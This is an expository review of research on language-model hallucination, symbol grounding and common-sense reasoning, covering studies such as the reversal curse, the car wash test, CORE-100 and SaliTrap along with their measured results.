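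The "correct answers" in the proof are also peculiar because they depend on the models' outputs rather than on anything in the world. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the everyday example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. The paper also counts a refusal as a failure. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, so their database that never hallucinates doesn't contradict the theorem.

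The diagonal argument is a rigorous proof, but it doesn't depend on training or neural networks, so it applies equally to MYCIN. It therefore can't explain why a chatbot invents legal cases and a library catalog doesn't. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to mean that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, not eliminate it. This advice is sensible even without the theorem.

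### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a simpler argument in talks from 2023. If each token a language model generates has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a 1,000-token answer is almost certain to be wrong.

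The arithmetic is right, but it assumes errors are independent. They may instead cluster in the questions a model doesn't understand. If a model gets every token wrong in 1% of its answers and every token right in the rest, its average accuracy per token is still 0.99, but 99% of its answers are correct.

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are final, but reasoning models can correct their intermediate steps. If a model corrects 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises from 37% to 90%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case, and its correctness depended on checking by Lean. If each of its 17 million lines had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of an uncorrected error, the chance of a correct proof would have been about 1 in 24 million.

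Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean, and models don't always make good use of feedback. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game on a three-by-three board, without letting them run code. The models made invalid moves, and feedback helped only some of the time. Errors can therefore still accumulate in long tasks, at a rate that depends on the checking as well as the length.

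Claims that models face a fixed limit on long reasoning have held up poorly. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reported that models' trouble with multistep logic puzzles suggested "a hard limit to their abilities". Less than two years later, models were producing proofs of famous conjectures.

### Failures predicted from next-word training

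In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues worked out how a system trained to predict the next word should behave, then tested their predictions. Such a system should do better when the task is common in text and when the right answer is a likely string of words, even if the task is purely mechanical. One test used a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a program that followed it would have done equally well.

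McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely one, and it needed fewer intermediate steps to reach such answers. Training with rewards for correct answers had weakened the effect of answer probability but not removed it. The result is two years old and does not show how far the effect persists in current models.

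The reversal curse can also be derived from the training objective. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes the mother's name more likely after the son's, but nothing in the objective makes the son's name more likely after the mother's. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. When they trained models on invented facts in one order, the models did no better than chance when tested in the other order. McCarthy had made a similar complaint about if-then rules, each of which covers only one use of a fact.

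The curse affects what a model stores in its weights. If the sentence is in the current conversation, a model can usually reverse it. In 2024, researchers at Meta largely removed the problem in their tests by training models on text in both directions. In 2025, the developers of LLaDA, a language model that fills in hidden words in any order, reported that it completed poems backward better than GPT-4o. The reversal curse thus follows from a particular way of training and goes away when developers change it.

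### A model trained on the 15 puzzle

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, produced a failure of this kind in a model he trained from scratch. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia used a conventional algorithm to solve a million random starting boards. He wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one for each move and a period at the end. He then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on these sentences.

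The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it played exactly the algorithm's moves. It can't have memorized the solutions, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

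The choice of training boards caused the failure. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably not include one. The model had learned a method that works on well-scrambled boards, and nothing in its training penalized it for failing on easy ones. It was still confident because pre-training makes a model calibrated on average over the kind of data it trains on, and boards that almost never occur there hardly affect the average.

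Bhatia's model shows that a learned system's success on hard boards may be no evidence that it can solve easy ones, though it would be for a person. His model was trained only on random boards, however, and a training set with plenty of easy boards might well have prevented the failure. Large language models are trained on far more varied material, but their training text may have a similar gap, because people seldom write down what every adult takes for granted. Results from a puzzle can't establish whether this gap is why language models sometimes fail elementary questions.

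## Knowledge without contact with the world: the argument and its tests

Some critics think words can't convey common sense to a system that has never encountered the things they describe. If they are right, developers couldn't solve the problem by paying people to write down whatever training text leaves out because every adult takes it for granted. The psychologist Stevan Harnad made this argument about symbolic systems in 1990, and others have since applied it to language models. These arguments combine a prediction about what such systems will be unable to do with a claim about whether their words mean anything. Experiments can test the prediction, but the claim about meaning is harder to test.

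### Harnad's dictionary

A programmer could replace "bacteroides" with "X17" throughout MYCIN's rules, and the program would reach the same conclusions. The word refers to bacteria only for the people who wrote the rules and the physicians who read the advice. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, called such meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" and asked how a system could have meanings of its own.

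Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more unknown characters. He thought an adult might just manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, because an adult already has a first language and knows the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language this way would never get started, and he thought the same was true of a purely symbolic program.

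People can learn some words from other words, without direct contact with the things they name. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from being told that a zebra is a striped horse. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) therefore examines how many words a person must learn by other means before a dictionary can teach the rest.

Harnad proposed to build a system that starts with sensory input. It would first store copies of what its sensors receive, which is enough to tell two horses apart. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It would combine names by rules only after that. He rejected the easier plan of connecting a camera to a finished symbolic program, because most of the difficulty is in picking out the things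 that symbols refer to.

Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features, so he saw them as part of the solution. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text has no more contact with horses than the dictionary does.

### The octopus and the limits of text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of text can solve the problem. They imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it still passes as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks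 how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller underestimated how well a network can generalize from text to new requests. They thought the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the deception.

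Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that intent is outside language. Good performance therefore can't refute their conclusion. They concluded that if a system learned from text alone to translate as accurately as other systems, accurate translation would not require understanding.

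The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text, which are fewer than people often assume. One of its examples is a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller accepted that the model could partly learn the meaning of the code if it could recognize and interpret tests that pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs. Developers now routinely reward models for code that passes such tests, and for answers that people prefer. The chatbots of 2026 are therefore not language models in Bender and Koller's sense, and their impossibility argument doesn't directly apply to them.

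Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), focused more on how much words leave out than on reference. A musical score omits much of what a listener hears and nearly all of the physical skill needed to play it. Language similarly compresses the world, and people can fill in what is missing because they share nonverbal experience. They concluded that a system that learns only from language will always fall far short of people, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". As evidence, they noted that models could explain long division but not do it, and lost track of a conversation after about a paragraph, two limitations that current models no longer have.

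LeCun has since quantified the argument in talks, estimating that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's comparison of this total with the text used to pre-train a modern language model, which is about as large and would take a person some 400,000 years to read. But raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. People born blind receive none of this visual data and still acquire common sense. The comparison does show that children learn from very different information than language models do, and from far fewer words.

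### Replies about reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued that a concept's meaning is mostly its role in a network of other concepts, rather than the things it refers to. "Justice" refers to nothing anyone can point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there aren't any. People would also recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one made of scent and used by ants, because they know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that it will be delivered. Text contains evidence of this network because people used their concepts to write it. The octopus may therefore know a good deal about coconuts without knowing what one looks like.

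An experiment with GPT-3 supports part of this reply. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the model a few color names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each color, then asked for the codes of other colors. The model did well. It had apparently learned from text how colors relate to each other, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set of colors to the codes.

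Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss this result in *The Vector Grounding Problem* but don't think a matching structure is enough. Many networks of concepts are internally coherent, and something has to determine which one is about our world. For instance, if someone swapped "left" and "right" in every sentence ever written, the relations between words would hardly change.

They argue that language models have two further ties to the world, one of which is a causal chain. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, who learned it from someone who had. A model trained on human writing is one more link in that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models may inherit reference from the community whose words they learn.

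The other tie to the world is a standard of correctness outside the text. A smoke detector's job is to detect fires, so a silent detector in a burning kitchen has failed. Pre-training gives a model only the job of predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when people then rate its answers for truthfulness, the model acquires the job of describing the world correctly, and a false answer becomes a misrepresentation. One weakness of this argument is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the standard combines the facts with the raters' opinions.

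Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that cameras or bodies would settle whether a model's words are about anything. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far more information than a language model about how things look and move. But it would still have only recordings that other beings made, so if secondhand contact is the problem, adding pictures doesn't solve it. They claim that language models' words can be about something, but not that the models understand anything.

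### Ratings of sensory concepts

A model may know less than people do about how flowers smell, whether or not its word "flower" refers to flowers. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes looking for measurable differences between systems with and without grounding. If there are none, there is little reason to think grounding affects what a system knows.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, summarize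 the results for four models: GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on text and images. The models agreed with people best on the ratings that didn't involve the senses or the body, less well on the senses and least well on bodily action. GPT-4 and Gemini did better than the text-only models on ratings related to vision.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations for the two GPT models. A correlation of 1 means a model ranked the words exactly as people did, and 0 means no relationship between the two rankings.

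| Ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or bodily (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and bodily (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the ratings most closely related to vision, which suggests that its training on images helped. However, OpenAI had changed much else between the two models and disclosed little of it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 has never tasted anything, but its taste ratings matched those of individual people as closely as those people's ratings matched each other, so text evidently contains a lot of sensory information.

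Part of the remaining gap may come from how models use what they have learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory ratings. The training supplied some of the information that people get through their senses, although the model gained no senses itself.

### Knowledge that models don't use unprompted

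In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They repeated two psychological studies in which people had listed whatever properties or situations came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". When repeating the first study, they had each model list four items for each of 293 words. Another model sorted the items into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association. The researchers then checked whether the models drew on the same categories as people for the same words.

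The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models mentioned feelings and inner states much less often than people did, and relied more on verbal associations. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other far more than they resembled people. The people in this study had responded to German words and the models to English translations, but the second study, which used different words and categories, gave almost the same result, with correlations of 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

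The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly for ratings. Each model rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly it related a word to emotion or touch. The best model reached 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.87, and larger models did better than smaller ones. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human figure for ratings but only 32% for free listing.

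So the models have much of the relevant information but don't draw on it as people do unless someone asks. Brachman and Levesque emphasize this difference between having knowledge and applying it unprompted in their account of common sense. The models differed from people, but associating "justice" with "law" rather than with a feeling of anger is not an error. Lack of a body is also not the only possible cause of the difference. Models that had only been pre-trained resembled people somewhat more, so post-training seems to have widened the gap. Training on images did not close it, as far as Chlapanis and colleagues could determine.

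### Correct definitions and wrong laws

Failures to apply a concept are more serious. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked models to define literary techniques, psychological biases and ideas from game theory, and then to use them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and it acknowledged this when asked about its choice. Models nearly always defined the concepts correctly but often failed to recognize, produce or edit examples of them.

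Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for a model's apparent grasp of a concept it has not understood, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, so a student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly has usually understood. A model may fail in ways that no person would, so correct answers to the same questions are weaker evidence that it has understood.

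These results are a particular problem for Piantadosi and Hill. If the meaning of a concept is its role among other concepts, a model that can define a rhyme but not produce one has only part of the concept. The results also fit Browning and LeCun's distinction between explaining something and being able to do it. But they don't clearly show that the models fail because they lack a body. People usually learn about rhyme by hearing it, but they don't need hearing to apply a definition from game theory. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rate may be quite different now.

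A study of planetary orbits shows that a system can also miss the underlying principle when no words are involved. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the type used in language models on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains all such paths with one formula:

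F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them, and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formulas were not Newton's and differed between groups of solar systems. The network had apparently learned many local shortcuts for predicting positions instead of one law.

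The network was small and specialized, so the result doesn't mean that a large model can't use Newton's law, which will have appeared many times in its training text. It does show that accurate prediction doesn't prove a system has an accurate picture of the world. The network was also trained on the planets' positions rather than people's descriptions of them, so more direct data don't guarantee that a system will learn how things work. This matters for proposals to train models on video or through robots.

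### Competence and meaning

None of these experiments can settle whether a model's words have meaning, because the competing positions differ over what meaning is, not over what the models did. If a model's ratings for leg movements are poor, Piantadosi and Hill could say that it lacks one part of the concept "kick", while Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that its word still refers to kicking. Even if the ratings had been perfect, Bender and Koller could still have attributed them to patterns in the text.

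The evidence about competence is clearer. Text conveys information about the senses and the body less well than other information, but better than Browning and LeCun's argument suggests, and images seem to help. The largest gaps in the newer experiments appeared when models had to use information they could state when asked. A lack of grounding doesn't obviously explain these gaps or the car wash errors, since a model can learn from text that the car has to be at the car wash.

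### Learning as children do

Stefik and Price nevertheless think the remedy is experience. They recall an early program that captioned a photograph "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building". The man and the horse were a bronze statue. A child who has played with toy animals and ridden a pony knows that a real horse wouldn't stand still on a pedestal. The program had learned from millions of photographs, but it had never chosen what to look at next, or acted and seen the result.

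The proposed alternative, developmental AI, would start a robot with a few built-in abilities and let it acquire others in roughly the order children do. It would learn to recognize and handle objects, then to pursue multi-step goals, imitate, play and finally communicate. Each stage would supply what the next one needs. Dealing with people would also teach the robot that others have different aims and that not everything they say is true, so it would learn to question what it reads.

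Research on children supports the emphasis on interaction with other people. Bender and Koller cite findings that infants learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from brief sessions with a speaker but not from television, and that toddlers picked up a new word from someone who was attending to the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. But language models became fluent without any such interaction, so the way children learn is weak evidence about what a machine needs.

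The developmental approach has also produced much less so far. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stefik and Price conceded that the abilities of developmental systems "do not surpass those of pre-toddler children". They attributed this to missing stages, but there may be other reasons.

LeCun's approach imitates childhood less closely. He wants systems to learn, mainly by watching video, a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. In an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he acknowledged that this had turned out to be much harder than learning from text. A sentence has a limited number of possible next words, while the next second of a video can differ in countless details, most of them unimportant.

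In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To move an object, the robot receives a picture of the desired result. The model predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, the robot makes the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, and the process repeats. Robot arms used this method to pick up and place objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data. This is real progress in handling new surroundings, but it is still far from what a toddler does when he opens a door for his father.

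Interest in world models has grown. LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops them, and Worden reported in *AI and World Models* (January 2026) that new companies in the field were attracting large investments. Worden objected that most of these models cover only physical events, although an AI system's mistakes also affect people. A system that predicts where a ball will roll still can't predict who will be offended, or keep track of what it and a user both take for granted.

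No one yet knows whether experience would fix the failures that Stefik and Price list. The best test would give the same everyday questions to two systems of similar ability, only one of which had learned through a body and from people. The embodied system would at least have to hold a conversation, but in 2024 Stefik and Price still counted speech, reading and writing among the abilities that developmental AI had yet to acquire.

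## Experiments on common sense and small changes to a question

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, although that leaves the car at home. The problem contains a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out the obvious answer.

Four days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test by Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models. Each of 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose "drive" on a single try. Opper then asked every model ten times. Thirty-three never chose "drive", and five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite).

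Some of the right answers were accidents. In its single initial run, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose "walk". Ten runs are too few to measure reliability well, since a model that was wrong a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

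It is also odd that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times out of ten. The smaller model may have taken the car into account, or it may simply tend to recommend driving. One question isn't enough to tell which.

### The ambiguity objection

The most common objection to the test was that people would fail it too. Opper had the survey company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5, which chose it seven times out of ten, did about as well. Some of the other 28.5% of people may have pressed a button without thinking, but some may have understood the question differently, for instance by assuming that the car was already at the car wash.

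In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of everyday problems on which people agree. They dropped their own car wash problem because it failed their checks with human raters even after a rewrite. The checks covered the raters' agreement, their confidence and how natural the wording was, so the failure doesn't prove that the raters disagreed about the answer.

Ambiguity is a poor explanation of the models' answers, though. The reasons given in the wrong answers in Opper's test were that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response even included the point that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but its final answer was still "walk".

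In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked the same model 20 times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and it never recommended driving. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 19 times. The follow-up question gives away the answer, but the model would have had no reason to change its recommendation if it had been assuming that the car was already at the car wash.

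The objection does show that a question is a poor measure of common sense if more than a quarter of people get it wrong. Better tests use many questions, which researchers first try on people and then vary in controlled ways.

### Forerunners from 2024

In May 2024, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues first released the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, described in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026): if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers and tested GPT-4 on each one 60 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. GPT-4o had the best average of the models they tested at the time, at 59%, and most models stayed well below 40%.

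To test whether the models were bad at reasoning about family relationships or at addition, the researchers kept the description of Alice's family and changed the final question. Models that almost always failed the original question could work out the total number of girls, which has the same answer. They evidently had the necessary skills but didn't apply them reliably.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the problem, solved all four versions almost every time. But it failed on a new version that described both Alice and her brother Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original problem. They reproduced this pattern by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the original. The small model went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct, but still failed the new version.

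Reasoning models did better on average, but most were also sensitive to the numbers in the problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder math problems, but 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and averaged above 70%, although Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that these models had trained on similar problems. The variations cover only a few closely related problems, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before.

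In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns school word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues don't consider it conclusive evidence that strong models fail on simple problems, because models such as GPT-4o handled it well. Models struggled more with its companion test, GSM-NoOp, which adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by 17.5 to 65.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

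The Alice and kiwi problems test whether a model still answers correctly when nothing important changes. The car wash problem also needs a test in which a small change to the question reverses the correct answer. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk rather than drive.

### How distance competes with the purpose of a trip

Li and colleagues measured the effect of distance in seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. They didn't let the models write out an answer. They read off the probabilities that each model assigned to "walk" and "drive" as its final answer, and combined them in a score:

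s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive", and a negative score means the reverse. At a score of 2, "walk" is about seven times as likely.

The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, both for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, the score should start positive and turn negative as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because the car always has to come along. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape in all seven models, and the one for the car wash was lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

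s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) − δ

The Chinese model Qwen3-32B is a typical case. At 10 meters it scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, so "walk" was more than 100 times as likely as "drive" even for the car wash. "Drive" became the more likely answer at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash. The purpose of the trip made driving more likely, but the answer still depended on the distance.

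Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 meters away, no matter how the researchers phrased the question. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, with a score of +0.9, so an average shift of 2.5 was enough to make it prefer driving to the car wash. Anyone who tested it only on the car wash question would have concluded that it understood the problem.

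A constraint that only shifts the curve can still produce reliable answers if the shift is large enough. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the needed service, five of six models chose the right shop at every price. The models had no chance to reason in writing before they answered, so the curves describe their immediate inclination, which a model that reasons first may overcome.

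To find out how common the problem is, the researchers also wrote 500 questions with other hidden constraints, such as a store that is closed or a tool that can't do the job. They gave them to 14 models, including several of the best-known commercial ones, and let them answer freely. On questions with a hidden constraint, the models were right 84% of the time on average. Their lowest average, 61.5%, was on questions where something had to be present at the destination, as at the car wash. Here too, accuracy rose as the misleading detail became weaker, from an average of 70% to 84% on 19 problems that came in three versions.

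### Pairs of questions that differ in one fact

Even the 84% may be an overestimate. If every question in a test has a hidden constraint, a model can score well by always choosing the more cautious option, such as driving. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, the constraint applies to one question, and a small edit removes it from the other. One such edit replaces a couch, which nobody can carry on foot, with a lamp, which most people can.

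In each version, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the better option. The researchers then put every question to ten models seven times in July 2026. They defined a model's selectivity as how much more often it chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies:

selectivity = P(cautious option, with constraint) − P(cautious option, without constraint)

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always got both versions right would score 1. The human raters scored 0.867, but this is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. The table shows the results for five of the models, with selectivity calculated from unrounded figures.

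| | Cautious option, with constraint | Cautious option, without constraint | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Now imagine a program that answers "drive" to everything. On a test made up only of car wash problems, its accuracy is 100%. Its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0, because it takes no account of the constraint. Averaged over both versions of each question, its accuracy is only 50%. For any model, the amount by which the usual kind of test overstates this average is:

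overstatement = ½ × (rate of unneeded caution − rate of missed constraints)

For GPT-5.4 this is ½ × (0.31 − 0.08), or about 0.11, so its accuracy falls from 92% on questions with a constraint to about 81% over both versions. All ten models were too cautious more often than they missed a constraint, so a test without the second version would have overstated their accuracy. It would also have ranked them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which put it first on the usual measure, but it came fourth in selectivity.

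Selectivity is a good measure of whether an answer depends on the constraint, but it weights the two kinds of error equally. Someone who drives to pick up a lamp wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go home for the car. For a user who wants practical advice, the table's second column may matter less than the first.

The weakness in problems like the car wash reappeared in CORE-100. On the 16 pairs in which something has to be present at the destination, the ten models recognized the constraint 73% of the time, versus at least 92% for every other kind. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving less than half the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered these questions correctly every time, while GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. These results are more mixed than Li and colleagues' conclusion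 that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem. Some models may have benefited from training on discussions of the original question, which had spread widely by then.

### Questions with an impossible premise

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reported much lower scores on SaliTrap, their set of 1,145 questions that each ask for a plan or calculation that makes no sense. In one, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of goods with 28 amusement park tokens and asks how much is due after a discount. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam taken the day before yesterday. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models scored below 30%.

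These percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, and Wu and colleagues don't present them that way. They kept a question only if a strong model had answered it incorrectly, and they used software to rewrite questions that were too easy. The four models they used for this included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so those two were tested partly on questions chosen because they had failed them. The questions also contain about six distracting figures on average, and models did worse as that number increased.

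The scoring was also strict. A model failed if it pointed out that the supermarket wouldn't accept the tokens but still calculated the bill. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, gave this kind of answer 44% of the time. It is debatable whether such an answer lacks common sense, since the warning tells a shopper what they need to know, but it does show that a model can recognize a problem without adjusting the rest of its answer.

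Wu and colleagues argue that the models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the trap and complied anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the central claim was realistic. The models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. This result is unsurprising, because the models had already noticed the problem in these cases. The experiment leaves out the cases in which a model noticed nothing, where the knowledge might be missing.

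Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers told two models to check, before answering, whether the tools, materials and conditions in the question made the task possible. The instruction supplied no facts, yet GLM-5.1's success rate on the full set rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The share of answers in which GLM-5.1 raised no objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4%. Both models must therefore have had much of the knowledge they needed. In the studies of abstract words and of potemkin understanding, models also failed to use knowledge they could state when asked.

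### Whether instructions fix the problem

CORE-100 gives less reason for optimism about such instructions. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, a small increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke down the goal. Listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.04 because the model became more cautious when caution was unnecessary.

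An instruction to imagine that the most important place or resource was unavailable did far more damage, cutting DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model's accuracy on questions with a constraint hardly changed, so the usual kind of test would not have detected this side effect.

The two sets of results are compatible, because an instruction to look for constraints had less room to help on CORE-100 than on SaliTrap. GPT-5.4 already recognized 92% of the constraints in CORE-100 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 100%, whereas SaliTrap consists of questions that models tend to get wrong. SaliTrap also contains no sensible tasks, so its results don't show whether the same instruction makes models object to good plans.

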